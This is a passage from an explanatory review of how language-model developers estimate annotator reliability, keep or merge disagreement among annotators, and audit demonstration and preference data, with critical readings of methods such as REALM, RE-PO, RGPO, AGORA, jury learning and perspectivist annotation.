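The researchers tested REALM on four human-labeled text datasets: Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks, Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, sentences from film reviews, and Reddit comments expressing various emotions. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small and fairly old language model, on either one label per item or all the available labels. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 250-million-parameter version.

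| Dataset | Ordinary, one label | REALM, one label | Ordinary, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On the first three datasets, REALM scored highest in all 12 combinations of dataset, model size and number of labels, beating the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. Its lead averaged 4.2 points with one label per item, where the only alternative was ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 points with multiple labels, where majority voting and Dawid-Skene could also be used.

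The researchers chose annotators in a way that favors methods like REALM. For each of the two Wikipedia datasets, they kept the 150 annotators who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. For the film reviews, they kept the top 20 and bottom 20. An ordinary pool contains many people of middling skill, so estimating skill would probably help less there. GoEmotions served as a control because its raters were trained and similar in quality, which left nothing to gain from estimating their skill. REALM did no harm on that dataset, scoring between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best alternative.

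### What the simulations add

The researchers also simulated three annotators of known accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with three model sizes and three patterns of error. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average. In statistical tests of the 135 single-dataset settings, it was significantly better in 99 and significantly worse in 4. It also ranked the annotators correctly without using any reference answers.

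Seven of the ten defeats were on PubMedQA, where the answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". A flaw in the simulation is a likelier cause than the paper's explanation, the small training set. All seven occurred with "systematic" errors, where an annotator who errs picks the option a fixed number of places after the right one, apparently one, two or three depending on the annotator. With only three options, moving three places leads back to the right answer, so one supposedly unreliable annotator never made a mistake.

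The same thing happens to the annotator who moves two places on PIQA, which has two options. This would explain why the paper's PIQA scores for the two larger models are identical whichever accuracies the researchers assigned. Without the 18 affected settings, REALM wins 141 of 144.

PIQA also produced the largest gain. When one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, the largest model answered 26.3% of questions correctly with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5% with REALM. Each question has two options, so the two weak annotators were wrong far more often than chance, although the paper describes them as close to random. The three annotators therefore form the mix of one expert and two people with a shared misconception, and their average accuracy is 0.37.

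The labels alone can't explain REALM's success here, because wrong answers fit them better than right ones. If the model always gave the right answer, REALM would rate the two weak annotators as guessers, and the lowest possible average loss would be about 0.57. That loss would fall to 0.45 if the model always gave the wrong answer and REALM rated the expert as the guesser. The pretrained model must therefore have already favored the right answers, which let REALM identify the expert before the other two annotators' labels could train the model toward wrong answers.

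Another test in the paper supports this explanation. When the researchers made the skill values adapt much more slowly, a smaller model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 65.7% to 40.9%. By the time REALM began to treat the weak annotators as unreliable, the model had presumably learned their answers.

A language model can thus help an outvoted expert's answer prevail if the model already leans toward that answer. That is a reasonable hope on factual questions. On moral questions, however, the model's leaning comes from its pretraining data, and annotators who share that leaning would look more skilled than those who don't.

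REALM cannot yet handle most demonstrations. Its formula requires a short list of possible answers because it models an unskilled annotator as picking from that list at random, and writing a paragraph has no clear equivalent to a random pick. A developer could reduce each demonstration to its stance and apply the formula to that, but the estimated skill would then partly measure how common a writer's opinions are. REALM also gives each annotator the same skill on every question in a dataset, although a version for several datasets allows an annotator's skill to differ between them.

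### Versions for preference comparisons

Comparisons fit these models more easily, because each has only two or three possible outcomes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that annotator j reports the correct preference with probability ηⱼ and the opposite one otherwise. If the language model gives the recorded preference a probability of p, the probability that the record is correct is

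w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training then moves p toward w, whereas ordinary preference training moves it toward 1. An annotator's η is the average w over all the comparisons they judged, and the method updates it during training.

Suppose the model gives a recorded preference a probability p of 0.2. If the annotator is right 90% of the time, w is 0.69, and training raises p considerably. If the annotator is right 60% of the time, w is 0.27, and training barely raises it. According to the paper, a very doubtful label reverses the direction of training, but under its formulas this happens only if the annotator's estimated reliability is below one half.

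The researchers added RE-PO to four preference-training methods and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. RE-PO improved on the standard version of every method for both language models tested, by up to 7.0 percentage points. A version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO gained the most in win rate corrected for answer length, rising from 28.5% to 35.5%. In a few cases, a simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain did better than RE-PO.

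The data for these runs did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated all the comparisons as one person's work. RE-PO could not estimate which annotators were more reliable, and used the model's own preferences to identify doubtful labels. The researchers also tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which identifies 227 annotators. There, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B.

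Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

Huang and colleagues use the full Dawid-Skene model in a method called RGPO. For each pair of answers, the hidden truth is that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. RGPO discards the estimated ties, then weights each remaining comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one side, the agreement is

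s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 when the annotators are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The comparison's weight in training is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2. With λ = 1, an even split gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous vote 0.88, so RGPO reduces the influence of a divided vote by less than half.

The researchers added RGPO to three methods of preference training, with two language models and two datasets. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose, and the other 4 fell by about a point or less. The largest gains came with SimPO, which had worked badly on HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings for helpfulness. On a test of difficult requests, Llama-3-8B's win rate after SimPO training was 26.1% with RGPO and 6.1% without it, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training. HelpSteer2 lacks annotator identities, so the method treated all ratings in the same position in the file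 as coming from one person.

RGPO achieves part of its effect by discarding comparisons that end in a tie. Replacing simple averaging with the Dawid-Skene estimate raised the share of ties from 12.3% to 29.0% on MultiPref and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2. The researchers describe the discarded comparisons as ambiguous and noisy, and many may be. But even the two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed about half the time, and some of the discarded comparisons probably reflect different ideas of a good answer. The benchmarks for RE-PO and RGPO measure how well a model answers requests in general, so they would not reveal the loss of a minority's values.

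### When annotators share their mistakes

The weakest part of the Dawid-Skene model is its assumption that annotators make errors independently. Suppose an expert answers every question correctly, while two other annotators share misconceptions that lead them to give the same wrong answers to 30% of the questions. Starting from a majority vote, the model takes the pair's answers as the truth. It therefore estimates that the pair are right 100% of the time and the expert 70% of the time, when the reverse is true. The next round of estimation gives the same result.

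When two annotators never disagree, the model's best explanation is that neither makes mistakes, so asking them more questions would not help. If each were independently wrong on 30% of questions with two possible answers, they would disagree on 42% of them. If enough of the pool shares Ben's misconception about living with one kidney, the model will treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

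Unreliable annotators can also mislead the model simply by outnumbering reliable ones. In one simulation in *REALM*, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, and all three answered every question. On science questions with four options, a model trained on the answers Dawid-Skene inferred was right 19.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy was 43.0% with majority voting and 56.6% with REALM.

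The results differed with a more favorable pool of annotators, whose accuracies were 90%, 50% and 10%. Dawid-Skene led REALM on four of the five datasets after 200 training steps, but REALM led on four after 2,000. Dawid-Skene's answers are fixed before training starts, and the model gradually memorizes the mistakes that remain in them. REALM can still revise its estimate of an annotator's reliability during training.

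### Too few answers, and the wrong kind of scale

Many demonstration datasets contain only one answer per prompt. The Dawid-Skene model can't estimate annotators' reliability from such data, because it fits any set of answers perfectly if it treats every annotator as always correct. REALM, ILEED and RE-PO instead compare each annotator's answers with the predictions of the model being trained on them, so their estimates of skill depend on what that model can learn or already predicts.

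An annotator who answers only a few items causes a similar problem. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low reliability scores had judged very few comparisons. A specialist hired for a few difficult questions could look unreliable for the same reason.

The model can also be wrong about what a true answer looks like. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studies how to combine ratings from several judge models, which developers increasingly use to select demonstrations. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene assumes that there are exactly five levels of true quality, and that all the answers at one level are equally good. AGORA, the alternative that Ahn proposes, treats quality as a continuous quantity θ. The probability that judge j gives an answer a rating of at least k is

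P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αⱼ · θ − bⱼₖ),

where αⱼ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow quality, and the thresholds bⱼₖ describe how strict the judge is. A strict judge's 3 and a lenient judge's 4 can therefore indicate the same quality.

Ahn proves that if quality is continuous, then as the number of items grows, AGORA approaches the highest accuracy any method could reach, while Dawid-Skene approaches a lower level, except possibly in special cases where the two levels are equal. Dawid-Skene also requires estimating more values, with 20 probabilities per judge on a five-point scale. A version of AGORA with five levels of quality has only five values per judge, because it uses the fact that a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5.

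This matters most in small datasets. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene's scores correlated less well with human ratings than a plain average of the judges did, on summaries (0.514 against 0.518), chat replies (0.702 against 0.715) and translations (0.420 against 0.441). On the full datasets, which ranged from 360 chat replies to 19,725 translated segments, Dawid-Skene did better than the plain average on all three. AGORA did better than both methods at either size, though its lead over Dawid-Skene on the full set of translations was only 0.001.

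Ahn notes that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share. If every judge model rates confident answers too highly, the combined scores for those answers will also be too high, and a better scale does not correct this.

### Questions without one true answer

On a contested question, a latent-truth model treats the minority's answers as evidence for the opposite answers. Suppose that five people answer many yes-or-no questions about markets in organs, blood and surrogacy, half of them worded so that "yes" favors the market. Three of the people oppose such markets and two favor them, and each answers against their usual view one time in ten. Starting from a majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that the three opponents are right 90% of the time and the two supporters 10% of the time.

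When the five then split along their usual lines over kidney sales, each of the three opponents' answers multiplies the odds against sales by 9. Each of the two supporters' answers does the same, because the model has inferred that these two are reliably wrong. A three-to-two vote therefore produces odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, against kidney sales. The answers would fit exactly as well if the two supporters were right and the three opponents reliably wrong. The model favors the opponents only because it starts from the majority vote.

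REALM would be less extreme, because its lowest skill value, like ILEED's, represents random guessing. At worst, it would give the two supporters' answers no weight, and the model would learn only the majority's view. RE-PO, like Dawid-Skene, can count a person's answers in reverse if it estimates their reliability at below one half.

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection, saying that their hidden preference only combines diverse judgments into a coherent signal and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. But the signal still favors one option in each comparison, and the model is trained toward that option however the researchers describe the signal. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) advise business researchers not to use language models as annotators at all when disagreement among experts is meaningful.

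A developer can still use latent-truth models on the factual claims within a contested answer. For example, the question of whether most people can live normally with one kidney has a true answer. A model that compares annotators on such claims could identify Ben's mistake, as long as most annotators don't share it. Emma and the informed supporters of kidney sales would agree about the facts, so the model would not lower its reliability estimate for either side.

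## Annotation that keeps disagreement

A latent-truth model assigns each question a single correct answer, even when informed people disagree, as they do about kidney sales. Perspectivist annotation avoids this by recording each annotator's answer separately. Developers can then train a model on all of the answers or on their distribution.

The idea comes from natural language processing, where datasets traditionally had one "gold" label per item. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the move away from this practice to critics such as Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests of models should take disagreement into account too. Otherwise, a model that gives Emma's answers fails every item on which most annotators disagreed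 with her. In 2023 Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Basile set out perspectivism as a formal position and called for models that combine many viewpoints instead of reducing them to a gold standard.

Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for disagreement that doesn't come from error. Xu and colleagues, including Plank, have since written that researchers first treated this variation as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve a model. They want developers to treat it as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values and because language models now influence what many people decide and believe.

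An experiment can test whether variation among annotations is a signal, because if it is, keeping it should make models better. But if keeping it is an end in itself, a developer should do so even when no score improves.

### Training on the spread of answers

The simplest technique replaces an item's single label with the distribution of its annotators' labels, which researchers call a soft label. If qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the model's probability for that label, the loss for the item is

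L = −Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ,

which is lowest when every pₖ equals qₖ. If three of five annotators oppose kidney sales and two support them, the model learns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, where a majority vote would teach it 1 and 0.

Training on the five labels one at a time has the same effect, so supervised fine-tuning on five demonstrations for one prompt already keeps the disagreement among them. Developers lose it when they collect only one demonstration per prompt or keep only the best of several. Low-temperature decoding can hide what remains.

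Some methods add a second penalty, λ · D(q, p), where D measures how far the model's distribution is from the annotators' and λ sets its weight. Others train on the merged label and the annotators' distribution together. Tommaso Fornaciari and colleagues proposed this in 2021 to make models less overconfident about ambiguous items.

These methods assume a short list of labels. Five written answers nearly always differ in wording, so a developer would have to compare something simpler, such as their stances. The model could write several answers to each prompt, and training could penalize it when their stances differed from the demonstrators'. This would be a new experiment, since the methods Xu and Jurgens describe predict labels and scores.

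A small panel also gives a poor estimate of the spread of views. If 10% of a pool hold a particular view, a random panel of five will include none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Modeling each annotator

A distribution records that two people in five support kidney sales, but not whether the same two would support payment for blood plasma. To preserve such patterns, some researchers give a model a separate output for each annotator:

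1. A shared part of the model converts an item x into an internal representation, h = f(x).
2. For each annotator j, a small predictor converts h into probabilities for that person's label, pⱼ(y | x).
3. Training reduces the prediction errors on the labels that annotators actually gave.
4. The finished model predicts how every annotator would label a new item, and the developer can see where the predictions differ.

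Each predictor learns from one person's labels, so this works poorly when thousands of people have labeled a few items each. Another approach represents annotator j by a list of numbers, eⱼ, and uses one predictor for everybody:

p(y | x, j) = softmax(φ(h, eⱼ)).

Here φ is a learned function that scores each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. People who answer alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens find that methods that share information between annotators tend to work best. Developers can also condition on groups, such as age or political outlook. NUTMEG, a 2025 method, combines this with latent truths by estimating a separate true label for each demographic group.

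A model trained on written demonstrations has to learn what each person would write as well as which side they would take. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They used the labels and one-sentence explanations from VariErr, and a similar dataset in which four annotators scored how closely one sentence paraphrased another.

The researchers first tested whether annotators had stable habits. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers and removed much of the influence of the item it described. A classifier then picked the right annotator out of four 57% of the time from one VariErr explanation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 explanations by the same person.

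They then trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters for a language model, for each annotator. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the annotator's labels and explanations, then DPO with the annotator's response as the preferred one and another annotator's response to the same item as the rejected one. The rejected responses were valid but less typical of the person. In VariErr, the two responses had the same label, so the preference was based on the explanations. Fine-tuning imitated the annotators better than prompting with examples or a profile of the person, and the DPO stage made the imitations easier to recognize.

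An imitation can be recognizable without expressing the person's values. The VariErr annotators also differed in how much they wrote and how often they used the first person, but human judges found that the imitations preserved patterns of reasoning too.

A developer with many demonstrators could instead tag each prompt to show which demonstrator wrote the response. The small models in Clarke and colleagues' experiments learned to link a trait to a user called Michael, so a model could plausibly link a moral outlook to a tag. The developer would still have to decide whose tag to use when the model answers the public.

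### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that decision explicit. A model learns to predict each annotator's label from the item and the annotator's identity and demographic group. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system uses that jury's predicted votes instead of the whole pool's.

A jury's makeup can decide its verdict. Suppose 70% of one group and 20% of another would accept a certain answer about kidney sales. On a jury with six members from each group, the expected share of votes in favor is 45%. With nine from the first group and three from the second, it is 57.5%.

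Gordon and colleagues worked with labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. For written answers, a predicted jury could vote on several of the model's drafts, or a developer could generate an answer with each juror's adapter and have the model explain where the answers differ. Both depend on how well a system can predict the judgments of people who disagree with the rest.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings. They examined how the error in predicting each annotator's ratings varied with how often others rated the same texts differently and how many texts the annotator rated. They measured the error as the mean squared error divided by the squared range of the rating scale.

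The mean squared error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is an increase of 250, which would turn a typical miss of 20 points into one of about 25. The number of texts an annotator had rated made no significant difference. More answers from Emma might therefore do little to improve predictions about her, although the researchers compared different people and did not test the effect of adding data.

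A likely explanation is that the algorithms learn partly from other annotators, and people with unpopular views have few others like them. But careless raters also disagree with everyone and are hard to predict. Asking people the same questions again would help separate the two groups.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines could improve accuracy by suppressing sincere differences between annotators, which perspectivists want to keep.

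### Five ways to handle disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) tested whether keeping disagreement changes the trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts related to gender, scoring toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

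The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into preference pairs and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the original models. The number of ratings for full consensus is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

| Method | Toxicity ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
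|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous cases | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But keeping every rating also left three times as many ratings as merging them, and about 20 times as many as requiring consensus. They do not report how many preference pairs each method produced, so differences in training set size could explain part of the methods' ranking.

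Preserving disagreement can't easily explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both left one rating per answer. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also erases disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, just as three ratings of 3 do.

Both successful methods let every rating influence the result, whereas a majority vote discards the losing ratings. With about three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did only slightly better than picking one rater. The experiment therefore supports using everyone's ratings more clearly than it supports keeping the ratings separate.

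Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views. GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers by one standard, and the study did not measure whether the models had moved toward the outvoted raters' opinions. If a minority considered blunt answers harmless, a model that represented them well would have received a worse score.

In another experiment in the paper, men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. When the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, the models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity. By that measure, a model that learns faithfully from men's ratings counts as worse. A fairer test of representation would use equal numbers of preference pairs, then ask people from both the majority and the minority to judge the results.

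### Answers that people would also accept

Comparisons and single demonstrations don't record which other answers a person would accept. For example, someone who dates Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, may also accept 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus*. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts on local subjects. Each prompt came with three answers by different language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, with a short reason. Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of the 321 sets of judgments. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support, so a method that keeps only the top answer would discard at least one that most participants accepted.

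The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it may appear. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The written reasons are better evidence that people accepted different answers on different grounds. On a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted some practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult.

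Chua and colleagues did not train a model, but a developer could use their method to collect demonstrations. After writing her own answer, Emma could mark which of the others' answers she would accept. She might accept a careful argument for legal sale and reject David's hasty one. Her marks would then help the developer distinguish her view of kidney sales from her view of the writing.

Such judgments might also reveal an answer that most of the group accept, even if few would have written it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model drafted shared statements from people's written opinions on divisive political issues, which helped small groups find common ground.

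### Objections and replies

A developer who keeps every answer may mistake errors for perspectives. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that recorded disagreement can mix real differences with confusion and fatigue, and cite a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. Xu and colleagues reply that they don't want to preserve clear errors, which developers can reduce by giving annotators better training and instructions. Ali and colleagues first removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or showing other signs of carelessness.

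Neither such filters nor repeated questions would catch Ben's sincere misconception, so a developer would have to check the facts in his answer before counting it as a legitimate view.

Cost is another objection. A budget for 10,000 demonstrations covers 10,000 prompts with one answer each, but only 2,000 with five answers each. Xu and colleagues accept the extra cost because they consider pluralism a basic design aim. A developer could also limit the cost by collecting several answers only for value-laden prompts. Projects that already collect several answers could release them individually at little cost. HelpSteer2 first included only average ratings and later added the individual ones.

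Models that condition on demographic groups can stereotype people by assigning each person the typical view of their group. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, political and ethnic group they compared, so people in the same group often disagreed. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. They also warn that a model with little data on a group may rely on stereotypes.

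A developer can avoid most of this by using demographics to recruit a varied pool of annotators, and training on each person's own answers without group labels. The problem that Lowmanstone and colleagues found remains, since their algorithms used no demographic data and still predicted unusual people worst.

Some views are also harmful. An annotator pool may include someone who believes that wives must obey their husbands, and a soft label represents this belief like any other minority opinion. Xu and colleagues describe how a court issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions beside it. A model could similarly report that some people hold a view without adopting it, but this is only a partial answer. Someone still has to decide which views a model may adopt, and whether the annotators have any right to make that decision.

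### When merging is justified

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers should handle disagreement according to the role they give their annotators. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training on preference comparisons through a reward model, but Coyne's three roles also apply to people who write demonstrations.

In the first role, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. Disagreement among them is therefore noise, and the developer may merge their answers or overrule them. In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They assessed prospective annotators partly on demonstrations written for sensitive prompts, and counted it against them if they agreed with the researchers less than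 75% of the time.

Annotators can also provide evidence about something the developer doesn't know. If the developer is trying to establish a fact, merging the annotators' answers can make the result more accurate. For example, when five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if the developer wants to know what a community believes, the evidence is the distribution of answers, which a majority vote would discard.

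Finally, annotators may have authority to decide how a model should behave, like a small legislature. Coyne puts jury learning in this category because the developer chooses whose votes count. Merging the annotators' judgments can still be legitimate, since legislatures also take votes, but the developer needs a moral justification for the voting rule. Majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. The annotators must also be a random or representative sample of the public, which a group of hired professionals rarely is.

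One answer about kidney sales can involve all three roles:

| Part of the answer | Role of the annotators | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most donors can live normally with one kidney | Evidence about a fact | Merge, with more weight for those who know the subject |
| How many people find organ sales offensive | Evidence about opinion | Keep the distribution |
| Whether to write formally or casually | Extension of the developer | Merge, or let the developer decide |
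| Whether the model should take a side | Authority | Let a representative group decide by a fair rule |

Coyne recommends a separate annotation process for each such part, because combining the roles can defeat their purpose. A developer who recruits a varied panel to represent the public, then removes members who disagree with company policy, no longer has a representative panel. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because if a developer asks only for "helpful" answers, Emma may write what she believes while Clara writes what she thinks the company wants. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators disagree so often.

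The roles also clarify what to do about harmful views. A developer who treats annotators as an extension can exclude such views. Annotators who provide evidence about opinion can show that a view is common, but that doesn't mean a model has to endorse it. Annotators with authority need not have unlimited discretion either. Coyne requires their judgments of harm to be reasonable interpretations of "harmful", though people can still dispute what is reasonable. Coyne also warns developers against claiming that annotators made a decision the developers controlled, because this can make responsibility for any harm appear to shift away from the developers.

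When a model writes demonstrations from principles its developer chose, as Claude does with its constitution, the principles extend the developer's judgment, and there may be no human disagreement left to record. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne also discusses, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a model then applies them to individual cases. This gives the public a role at an earlier stage, but the group still has to settle on one set of principles, so it merges its members' views before the model writes anything.

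## Auditing and cleaning demonstration data

A developer who keeps every annotator's answer also keeps the mistakes, while one who merges the answers may end up with a shared misconception. Either developer can check the data before training with an audit in six steps:

1. Record who wrote each answer, when, and under which instructions.
2. Draw a random sample.
3. Have two experts judge each sampled answer independently.
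4. Search the rest of the data for likely faults.
5. Measure the values that the answers express.
6. Train models on the original and the cleaned data, and compare them.

Most published audits concern preference comparisons, but a few examine instruction data or robot demonstrations.

### Who wrote what

Records of who wrote each answer, for which vendor and under what instructions, let an auditor trace a fault to its source. If forty answers contain the same misconception, the developer needs to know whether they came from one person, one vendor, or everyone who received a certain set of instructions. For answers written by a model, the equivalent record contains the model's version, its prompt and any filters.

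Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, would also record annotators' working conditions, including workload, breaks and what they had been reading beforehand. They suspect that stressful or distressing work changes which answers people prefer. Annotators who work under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, and their agreement would then hide the shift. This is still a hypothesis, though the paper includes a plan for testing it.

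Outsiders rarely see such records. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. The most informative documents date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave the ages, education and locations of its roughly 40 contractors and published their guidelines. Anthropic described its mostly American crowdworkers and released their comparisons. Meta explained how it tested people before they wrote demonstrations for Llama 2 and said that reviewers approved the demonstrations it used.

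For later models, Chalkidis found almost nothing about how companies chose or trained annotators. Some documents did not make clear whether the company had used human data. Possible reasons for the missing information include commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and the growing use of data written by models.

Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, by defining a target population and setting quotas for its groups. If developers also recorded annotators' backgrounds, they could later give more weight to groups underrepresented in the pool.

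### How many answers to read

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d².

If the expected error rate is 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence requires checking a random sample of 385 answers. The number is nearly the same for a dataset of 50,000 answers as for one of 5 million. Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many answers.

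If the auditor finds no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none in 300 puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of size n with no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

Some published checks use much smaller samples. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) examined 40 training answers and found clear factual errors in 11, or 27.5%. The 95% confidence interval is 16% to 43%. With a sample of 385 and the same error rate, it would have been about 23% to 32%. A model judged the answers and no person checked its verdicts, so a larger sample would not have corrected any mistakes it made.

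A small sample can reveal a common fault. *RoboAtom* (2026), a dataset of robot demonstrations, checked 20 recordings from each combination of source dataset and robot type. If 30% of a group's recordings had a fault, a sample of that size would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. But finding no faults in 20 recordings would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

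Correcting a sample of the data does little to fix the rest. For *Soro* (2026), a Tajik-language chatbot, native speakers reviewed several hundred of 40,000 generated examples and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The paper reports a "low defect rate" without giving a number. Whatever the rate was, it still applies to the examples nobody reviewed.

A simple random sample also gives little information about rare topics. If 1% of a dataset concerns contested moral questions, a random sample of 385 answers will include about four on those questions, so an auditor interested in values should sample them separately.

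Reading many answers by a few writers is less informative than the number of answers suggests, because one person's answers tend to have similar faults. If each writer contributes m answers and the correlation between faults in one writer's answers is ρ, a sample of n answers gives as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. With 35 answers from each of 11 writers and a correlation of 0.1, the 385 answers are equivalent to about 88 independent ones.

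### Judging each answer twice

Experts need to agree on what counts as an error before they start an audit. For *ProcVLM* (2026), people reviewed 92,465 robot recordings in which software had divided each task into steps and described each step. A recording passed only if every description was correct and every step began and ended within a second of the right moment. Of these recordings, 49.4% passed. In DROID, the largest collection, only 33.4% did, partly because many of the original task instructions were missing or vague.

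Failing a whole recording for one wrong step makes the data look worse than counting individual steps would. If a recording has ten steps and each is right 95% of the time, the whole recording passes only 60% of the time. An auditor of long written answers has the same choice between counting the answers that contain an error and counting the false claims in them.

Having a second expert check the same answers helps estimate how many faulty ones were missed. Suppose one expert finds 30 faulty answers, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The second expert found two thirds of the faulty answers on the first expert's list, so 24 is probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 36. Together they found 34, so they probably missed about two. This calculation assumes that the experts err independently, so it fails if they share a misconception that makes them miss the same faults.

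Cost may limit double judging to part of the data. In *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset of robot failures, two people judged each sample in a random 10%, and the rest had one judge each.

False alarms can distort the estimate as much as missed faults. If 5% of answers are faulty, and an expert catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the audit will show an error rate of 14% (0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.1). Testing the experts for consistency, as described earlier for annotators, would help, as would asking for their reasons. When two experts disagree about whether the law should allow kidney sales, the auditor should record the disagreement and not count either side as an error.

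### Searching for likely faults

If 10% of answers are faulty, a sample of 385 answers reveals only a few dozen faulty ones. To find more, developers use software that flags suspicious examples for closer inspection.

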